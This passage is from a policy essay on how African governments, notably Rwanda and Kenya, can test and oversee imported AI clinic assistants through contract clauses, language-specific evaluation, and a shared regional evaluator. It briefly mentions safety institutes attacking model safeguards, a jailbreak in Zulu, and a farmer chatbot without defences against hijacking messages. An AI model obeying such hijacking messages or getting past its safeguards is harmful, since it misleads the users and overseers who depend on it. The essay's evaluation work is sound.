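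An agreement has a clear advantage over a statute in a country like Rwanda because the company has consented to it, so the government does not need to establish jurisdiction over an office in San Francisco. Officials can also negotiate terms for a particular tool in weeks, while a parliament may take years to pass a law that covers every tool.

Rwanda has more bargaining power than its spending suggests. It pays Anthropic little or nothing for some of what it gets, so it cannot threaten to withhold much revenue. But Anthropic presents the memorandum as the first of its kind in Africa and will want to show it to other governments. If Rwanda publicly ended the cooperation because Anthropic would not report errors, the governments of Kenya and Nigeria would hear about it.

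However, a memorandum of understanding usually records intentions that no court will enforce. It covers only the participating institutions, not people who use free apps. It also expires, and the public can't rely on terms it has never read. A patient in Rwanda could look up a statute but cannot learn from either announcement whether Anthropic must tell anyone about a dangerous answer.

An agreement can therefore substitute for regulation only in settings a ministry controls, such as its own clinics and schools, and only if each programme's contract contains duties that somebody can check. For a clinic assistant, these duties would be the most useful.

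| Clause | What the contract would require |
|---|---|
| Local-language testing | Before launch, the supplier runs questions written by the ministry's own clinicians in every language the clinics use, and hands over all the answers as well as the score |
| Model changes | Sixty days' notice of a new version, a repeat of the test, and the old version until the new one passes |
| Incident notice | A warning within 24 hours if patients are still in danger, otherwise within ten days, including incidents in other countries that involve the same version |
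| Independent evaluation | Access for an evaluator whom the supplier neither chooses nor pays, and who can publish without its consent |
| Data | No training on patients' records without separate written permission, and deletion when the contract ends |
| Liability | An agreed sum for injured patients, backed by insurance, without a court case |
| Continuity and exit | A tested substitute, a fixed price for the notice period, and the ministry's data and instructions in a form another supplier can use |
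| Publication | The whole contract, apart from security details, on the ministry's website |

The test has to set a minimum score for each language. Suppose a ministry uses 800 questions in English and 200 in Kinyarwanda. The old version answers 97 per cent of the English questions and 92 per cent of the Kinyarwanda ones correctly, or 960 in all. The new version scores 99 and 86 per cent, or 964 in all. The total improves, but wrong answers in Kinyarwanda rise from 16 to 28. A contract that required only that the overall score not decline would allow clinics to use the new version.

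How long a study stays relevant also depends on notice of model changes. Penda's trial tested GPT-4o (Michigan Public, 2026), which OpenAI has since replaced several times. Penda designed its assistant to work with any general model. That is convenient for the clinics, but the trial's evidence may not apply to a replacement, which could be better on average but worse at something the trial checked.

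An independent evaluation can be inexpensive if the ministry plans it before the rollout. By a standard calculation, detecting a fall in treatment failures from 2.0 to 1.7 per cent would take about 63,000 patients, six and a half times as many as in Penda's trial. Doubling that to allow roughly for similarities among patients at the same clinic gives about 130,000. If 200 clinics took part, with half chosen at random to get the assistant first, and each saw 20 patients a day, they would reach that number in about a month. Follow-up calls at $3 each would cost $390,000, less than 1 per cent of the $50 million that OpenAI and the Gates Foundation have committed. Choosing the order at random wouldn't delay the rollout, because a thousand clinics can't all start on the same day anyway.

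The ministry should also have evaluators see some patients in person, because notes can mislead. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues did this at two clinics in Nigeria for *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (2026). Health workers drafted a care plan and could revise it after reading a language model's feedback. Doctors at the clinic examined and treated the same patients, then rated the plans from before and after the feedback without knowing which was which. Laboratory tests checked for common conditions. This costs more per patient than reading notes, so it suits a small sample within the larger study.

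### Keeping a service when the supplier's government intervenes

No clause in an agreement can make a developer disobey its own government. On 12 June 2026, the United States ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. The government gave no notice or end date, and lifted the order on 1 July. Yasmine Abdillahi notes in an article for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, that African governments learned of the order from the news. Few institutions anywhere yet depended on the two models, one of which had been public for barely a week. A similar order covering an older model used in hundreds of clinics would have done far more damage.

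A continuity clause should therefore require a substitute that the same government cannot also switch off. If the assistant runs on Claude, an OpenAI model protects the ministry against a commercial dispute with Anthropic but not against a US government order that cuts off both companies' models. An open-weight model already installed on the ministry's machines protects it against both. It may be weaker, and the ministry would have to test it on the same questions beforehand, because there will be no time once the main service stops. For a few weeks, a weaker assistant whose limits clinicians know is probably acceptable, and so is going back to printed guidelines.

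Hosting the model in Africa would help less than it seems to because, as Abdillahi notes, American export controls generally apply to the company and the technology wherever the server is. She thinks African governments should negotiate with developers and Washington as a bloc, because those that bargain alone accept poor terms.

If a ministry cannot get every clause, it should give up liability first. A company that provides a service free or at a discount will resist open-ended liability, and may leave over it. Clauses on publication, incident notice and notice of model changes are easy for the company to accept, and the ministry would learn a good deal about its partner if the company refused them. Without these clauses, the ministry would not find out about most of the harm that a liability clause is meant to compensate.

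### When the supplier also trains the officials

The company that supplies an AI model may also train the ministry officials who read the model's test results. Rwanda's memorandum provides for training in Anthropic's tools and AI literacy courses for public servants. The Kenyan declaration goes further, aiming to strengthen Africans' capacity to evaluate and govern advanced AI as well as to use it.

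The need for this training is real. Immaculate Kassait, Kenya's outgoing data commissioner, warned in November 2026 that reliance on foreign platforms and limited local expertise weakened the country in negotiations with technology companies, according to allAfrica's *Kassait Warns Kenya Is Playing Catch-Up As Foreign Firms Control Digital Infrastructure* (2026). Few organisations besides the developers are offering to train government staff at this scale, and developers know a lot about how their own models fail. A civil servant who has used Claude every day for a year will also ask better questions about it than one who has never tried it.

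But training shapes which questions officials think to ask. A developer's course on AI safety will naturally draw on its safety framework, which concentrates on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. An official could finish the course well informed about those risks without learning to check whether a model gives the right children's dose of a medicine in Kinyarwanda. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it, because people teach what they work on.

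Dependence on the supplier also grows in less visible ways. Officials who know only one company's tools will find its products easier to approve and a competitor's harder to judge. They may hesitate to publish a bad result about the company that pays for their training, particularly if next year's training places depend on its goodwill. The officials the company tries to hire are also likely to be the best ones.

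In Kenya, the Office of the Prime Cabinet Secretary and the foreign ministry will guide the cooperation, together with other institutions. Because a foreign ministry's job is to maintain partnerships, it is a poor judge of whether to end one. The health ministry or a regulator should be able to suspend a programme without the foreign ministry's permission.

A government can accept a developer's training and still limit the conflict of interest by having its programmers and its model evaluators trained by different organisations. Anthropic can teach Rwanda's programmers to use Claude Code, since at worst they become attached to a good tool. The few officials who will evaluate models should learn from an organisation that doesn't sell models, such as a university or another country's AI safety institute. Kenya's five-year agreement with Stanford University's Hoover Institution is a partial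 precedent (Whitehead, 2026, *Kenya Signs Five-Year AI and Data Pact With Stanford's Hoover Institution*). It covers the use of data and AI in policy, not model testing, but it brings in expertise from an organisation that has no model to sell.

The evaluators would still depend on the developer for access to the model, technical documentation and a contact at the company who answers their questions. The developer could also help pay for their work, provided that the money goes into a fund it does not control and is committed several years in advance. Rwanda could not easily staff such a team alone. If it trained five evaluators and two left for better-paid jobs, it would lose 40 per cent of its capacity to check the developer.

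## Proposals for a shared African AI evaluator

Several countries together could keep an evaluation team that Rwanda would struggle to keep alone. Orembo doubts that each of Africa's 54 countries could build a sophisticated evaluation body, and proposes a regional safety institute operating through the African Union. A year earlier, *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) had set out a five-point plan that included an African AI safety institute, an early warning system, tests in more than 25 African languages and a yearly forum. Only 26.8 per cent of the states covered by the paper's data showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI.

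### How safety institutes get access to models

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute is the obvious example to copy. It tests what frontier models can do, attacks their safeguards and runs "human uplift" studies, which measure how much a model adds to what a person could already achieve. Researchers might give one group of volunteers the model and another only a search engine, then compare how far each gets with the same laboratory task.

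Schwab and colleagues note that the institute has no statutory mandate and tests the models that companies choose to submit. Typically a company gives the institute's staff access to an unreleased model for a limited time, the staff report what they find, and the company decides what to change. Companies probably cooperate because the British government knows things about weapons and cyberattacks that they do not, and because it could legislate if they refused. An African institute would have less of this knowledge, and the governments behind it would have less power to legislate, at least at first.

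The international network of AI safety institutes, which the United States founded in November 2024, has ten members, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. They are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only African member, and no low-income country belongs. Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, represented it at the launch in San Francisco, as Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch* reported. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* explains that the network has since dropped "safety" from its name and made the United Kingdom its coordinator.

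Membership in the network gives Kenya a part in joint exercises, such as the ten-language test of safeguards, and a say in methods. In 2026 the network completed its first guidance for outside evaluators, which covers how to choose a benchmark and how to make two evaluations comparable, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). But membership does not give Kenyan officials access to unreleased models, because that depends on voluntary arrangements with the developers. Kenya also joined without a dedicated institute. Segun and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that no African country had one.

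### What Kenya and Eswatini have set up

Kenya's Communications Authority runs a regulatory sandbox in which firms test new AI applications under its supervision. This lets officials watch a product closely, but only if its maker applies, and the maker of a foreign chatbot that Kenyans already use has no reason to. Orembo calls the sandbox an encouraging first step but thinks Kenya still needs the technical capacity to evaluate imported frontier systems.

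Kenya is also working with countries including Australia and the United Kingdom on an AI safety declaration focused on protecting children, according to Capital FM Kenya's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026). A declaration could commit its signatories to testing, but they would still need someone to run the tests.

The newest institution is the AI Safety and Standards Centre of Excellence in Mbabane, Eswatini, which the Eswatini Standards Authority and its partner AICE Africa launched on 27 October 2026. allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre* (2026) reports that the centre wants a laboratory to test AI systems against international standards while taking account of African languages, data and infrastructure. The laboratory is still only a proposal, and the centre will start by modernising the standards authority's operations, including a new AI platform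 for certification and inspection. It will offer certification only if it can first obtain validated test methods, qualified staff and accreditation.

The centre plans to draw on ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Galdon Clavell and Magaard point out that this standard certifies an organisation's processes and documents, not how its AI systems behave. A supplier could therefore hold a valid certificate while its clinic assistant recommended triple doses in siSwati. If the laboratory is built, it should start by testing the answers AI systems give.

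### Tests in African languages

Translating an existing English test is a poor way to start. In *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, Dias describes how evaluators in India adapted a well-known American test of bias, which covered race, religion, disability and several other grounds, but not caste. Before they could test a model, they had to check and change the questions by hand, hire people to confirm that the questions made sense in India, machine-translate them into seven languages, have human translators correct the translations, and devise new ways to score the answers.

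Africa has between 1,500 and 3,000 languages, so tests in 25 of them would leave out nearly all the languages but a much smaller share of the people. An evaluator with a small budget has to choose what to test, and the French institute's advice is sensible. According to AISI, the institute recommends first identifying the decision the test will inform and what result would change it, then starting with a light test and going deeper only where there are signs of trouble.

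A light test of medical answers could use 100 questions in each of 25 languages. If a model gave dangerous answers to 2 per cent of questions in Hausa and 14 per cent in Kinyarwanda, chance would usually change the count by only one or two in Hausa and three or four in Kinyarwanda, so 100 questions would be enough to show which language was worse. The evaluator could then ask the model 1,000 questions in each of the five worst languages. The two rounds would produce 7,500 answers for each version of a model, which would take 625 hours to check at five minutes an answer.

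The test questions should stay secret, because a developer that had them could train its model to answer them. The evaluator can publish the scores, the method and a few example questions.

### The cost of a small version

Galdon Clavell and Magaard put the average budget of the existing institutes at $10 million a year, with staffs of a few dozen. In 2024, Canada gave its institute C$50 million over five years, or about US$7 million a year. If an average institute has 40 people, it spends $250,000 a year on each, and at that rate a team of 20 would cost $5 million a year.

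An African evaluator could probably do it for less, since salaries are lower and language tests need little computing. The table uses assumed prices to give a rough budget for 20 staff who test 20 model versions a year.

| Item | Basis | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Technical evaluators | 8 at $100,000 | $800,000 |
| Language coordinators, clinicians, lawyers, managers | 12 at $50,000 | $600,000 |
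| Writing and checking questions | 25,000 questions, half an hour each, $20 an hour | $250,000 |
| Checking answers | 150,000 answers, five minutes each, $20 an hour | $250,000 |
| Computing and API fees | Mostly for running open-weight models | $200,000 |
| Office, travel, security | | $400,000 |
| **Total** | | **$2.5 million** |

Staff account for more than three quarters of this cost. Putting 7,500 questions to a model through a paid API might cost $300, at 2,000 tokens a question and $20 per million tokens. Testing whether a model can plan a cyberattack by itself costs far more, because the model has to work for hours on each attempt. A small African evaluator should leave those tests to the British and American institutes and use their published results.

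Computing power is still hard to get in Africa. An essay published by Brookings cites a survey of African data scientists in which 1 per cent had a graphics processor (the chip that runs AI models) on their own premises and 4 per cent paid for one in the cloud. The others used ordinary laptops or free services with tight limits. In Kenya, one such chip cost three quarters of annual income per person. Governments and donors have begun to share computing power. UNDP's *Nairobi AI Forum 2026 Drives AI Adoption and Impact* (2026) describes a scheme for 130 African innovators working on climate, food security and speech in local languages. The same kind of donor could also fund a shared evaluator.

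### Open-weight models as a substitute for access

An evaluator can repeat a test on the same version of an open-weight model a year later, and can compare the model's answers with and without its safeguards. Testing open-weight models also covers much of what African developers build on.

The results do not apply to closed models, though. If a clinic's assistant runs on Claude or GPT, testing Qwen won't show whether the assistant recommends the right doses. The strongest models are closed, so testing open ones is also a poor way to find the newest dangers. The Brookings essay, written in early 2025, adds that African researchers who use what developers choose to share still depend on those developers and their governments. It cites an African researcher who said developers met his requests for access with scepticism. Its main example of this dependence was an American rule that would have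 restricted exports of the most advanced model weights. Washington withdrew that rule in May 2025, but its order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a year later showed that the general worry was justified.

Special access from the developer matters less than it seems for most of what an African ministry needs to know. Anyone can pay to use a released model through its API, which provides the same version nurses will use. An evaluator could test it in Kinyarwanda on the day of release and publish the results within two weeks. Early access is still valuable because the developer could correct faults before they affected patients, and because an outsider using the API cannot see what classifiers or monitoring the company runs alongside the model.

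The Brookings essay suggests that an African evaluator become good at something developers need and find hard to buy, such as testing in African languages, and offer it in exchange for early access to models. This seems realistic, because a developer that learns of a jailbreak in Zulu before release can avoid embarrassment in all its markets. To stay independent, the evaluator should agree with the developer beforehand that it will publish its scores once the model is on sale.

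### Authority to act on the results

Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped have a body that evaluates AI. Only the EU's AI Office can act on its findings. The others can publish a report or inform a ministry, but they cannot make a developer change a model. Schwab and colleagues conclude that evaluators outside the EU lack authority rather than capability.

An African evaluator with no power over developers could still matter a great deal if governments bound themselves to its results. Japan's procurement guideline, for example, tells officials to verify an AI system before they put it into use and again after a major model update. The Australian state of New South Wales made its AI assessment framework mandatory for its own agencies by circular, without a new statute. An African finance ministry could likewise instruct public bodies not to buy or renew an AI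 clinic assistant without a recent score from the shared evaluator. The instruction would not cover free apps, so the evaluator could only warn the public about those.

Most of the provisions in the mapping name a kind of test but set no pass mark, so a supplier can comply even if its model does badly. The evaluator should publish error rates and let each government set the pass mark, much as national authorities will keep the final decision under the African Medicines Agency. A country with a pharmacist in every clinic might accept an otherwise useful tool that gives 3 dangerous answers in 100, but a country whose clinics each have one nurse should refuse it.

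### Systems already in use

An exact copy of the British institute would miss much of the harm AI does in poorer countries, because its mandate would not cover systems already in use. These include those that allocate welfare, rank hospital patients and advise farmers, many of which contain no frontier model.

An unreleased audit of a Latin American child-welfare system, described by Galdon Clavell and Magaard, shows what such examinations can find. The system's developers reported a score of 0.94 out of 1 for how well it ranked children by risk. The score looked excellent mainly because only 3 children in 1,000 were ever separated from their families, and the system correctly ranked the many who were never at risk. At the alert threshold, it caught 73 per cent of the children who were later separated. A caseworker who took 0.94 to mean "94 per cent accurate" would have trusted the system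 too much.

The same organisation assessed thirteen systems in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region between 2022 and 2026, with German development funding. The assessments were lighter than audits, but the assessors found something to improve in every system. For Rwanda's landslide warnings, they advised adding data on where people live and build. For a chatbot that advises farmers in Kenya and India, they asked who would be responsible for a wrong answer, since different organisations supplied the data, the model and the service. They also found no organised defence against messages written to hijack the chatbot.

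The developers in these projects opened their code and data willingly, with the funder's encouragement. Amnesty International, which had no such backing, was refused access when it tried to audit a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana. An African evaluator would be in a much stronger position with the owners of deployed systems than with frontier developers, because the owner is often a ministry or a local firm with a public contract, and a government can order its own agencies to cooperate.

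I would therefore have a small evaluator spend roughly half its effort testing released frontier models in local languages and half on public systems that already make decisions about people.

### Whether staff would stay and governments agree

A developer can pay a good evaluator several times what a public body in Nairobi can. Pooling staff across countries reduces the harm when evaluators leave. If each evaluator has a one in three chance of leaving in a given year, a country with two has a one in nine chance of losing both, while a shared team of eight has about a 2 per cent chance of losing six or more. This assumes they leave independently, but a developer that opened an office nearby might hire half the team at once. The shared body can also rely on part-time pharmacists, teachers and translators, whom developers seldom recruit for full-time jobs.

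Some staff departures to AI developers would help, because a former evaluator may insist that the company test its models in Hausa. But staff should not evaluate a company's model while negotiating a job there, so the shared evaluator needs a rule requiring them to declare job talks and step aside.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard think evaluators are scarce because too few people pay for evaluation, since people develop the skills when there is paid work. The thirteen assessments suggest that an organisation can find skilled people when somebody pays. Training could come from universities such as JKUAT in Kenya, a founding member of a United Nations-supported network for AI training that began work in July 2026.

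Disagreement among governments is the more serious threat to a shared evaluator. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) compared the AI strategies of thirteen African countries and found that all of them heavily emphasised development. It rated their attention to safety as high in two countries, Nigeria and Morocco, and low in six, including Senegal, Egypt and Zambia. South Africa has also looked to another forum, the BRICS group of emerging economies. In September 2026 President Cyril Ramaphosa proposed that BRICS create a mechanism for independent scientific evaluation of AI (Whitehead, 2026, *Ramaphosa Proposes BRICS Mechanism for Independent Scientific Evaluation of AI*).

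Waiting for all of the African Union's members might delay the evaluator for a long time. The African Medicines Agency took about seven years to go from its founding treaty to its first technical committees. Five or six willing governments could start the evaluator themselves, as five small states did with their telecommunications authority, using a contract and a host university, and offer the results to everyone. The African Union could adopt the evaluator later, and developers would then take it more seriously.

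Governments may agree on doses but disagree about surveillance or elections. A test of whether a model will help compile files on journalists would embarrass some members, and they might try to stop it. The founding agreement should let the director publish any completed evaluation without a vote. Njaaga's *Who gets a say as Africa races to write AI rules?* describes a new African council on AI in the public interest that will advise governments. The council could also protest if a government suppressed a result.

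### Whether the money would save more lives elsewhere

The hardest objection is that the money could save lives elsewhere. Charity evaluators such as GiveWell estimate that the best malaria programmes save a life for roughly $5,000. At that rate, $2.5 million a year would save about 500 people each year.

The faulty clinic assistant from the earlier example caused 14 extra deaths a month in one country. An evaluator that found the fault three months sooner than anyone else would save 42 lives, so it would need to find twelve such faults a year to match the malaria programme. If the same fault affected ten countries, finding it once would save 420 lives, and two such finds a year would more than match the programme. A shared evaluator is therefore easiest to justify when it tests models and assistants that many countries use and when all their ministries act on the results. If it wrote careful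 reports for only one ministry, the money would probably do more good spent on mosquito nets.

Iluobe and Selvan dispute the argument that AI safety is a luxury for countries short of clinics and schools. They say that disinformation, misuse of surveillance and job losses are already happening, and that large technology companies influence which issues governments treat as urgent. This shows that the harms are real, but not that an evaluator is the best thing to fund next.

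A better reply is that the money need not come from health budgets. The evaluator would cost $2.5 million a year, a twentieth of the $50 million that OpenAI and the Gates Foundation have committed to African clinics. That cost is also about 1/24,000 of the $60 billion AI fund that African governments announced in 2025, though the announcement doesn't mean the money has been raised. A funder that will spend on AI in clinics anyway is choosing between more AI and somewhat less AI that has been properly tested.

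### The United Nations and British proposals

allAfrica's *Global Push for AI Governance Amid Warnings of 'Catastrophic Harm'* (2026) reports that governments, companies, academics and civil society groups met for two days in Geneva in July 2026 to discuss how to regulate AI, at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The United Nations Secretary-General, António Guterres, argued there that if countries align how they test AI, measure risk and assign responsibility, safety will travel with the technology. Orembo, who followed the dialogue, objects that this assumes agreement on what safety means. The safety session dealt with making national frameworks compatible. A Pakistani delegate complained that a small group of countries and companies writes the standards, and Costa Rica's science minister said that evidence about AI's risks will be concentrated where AI infrastructure is. An African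 evaluator would address the minister's point by producing evidence outside those places.

On 23 November Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, lists human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use among the compact's subjects.

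Either proposal could give an African evaluator a right to test models before release, which it cannot get by bargaining alone, but neither is likely to do so unless someone pushes for it. Burnham's main concern is that AI may soon improve itself without human direction, which leads to tests of autonomy and control run by existing institutes. The text could easily omit tests for other harms, such as wrong doses given in Kinyarwanda.

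The African Union has its own seat in the G20 and can ask that the clause on independent checks name regional evaluators among those entitled to access, and that the clause on disclosure cover results by language. Both requests would be more convincing if an evaluator already existed, even a small one with a few published scores. The centre in Eswatini plans to hold a summit on AI safety and standards in July 2027, while Britain still has the G20 presidency and a few months before Guterres's deadline. African governments could agree on a joint position there.
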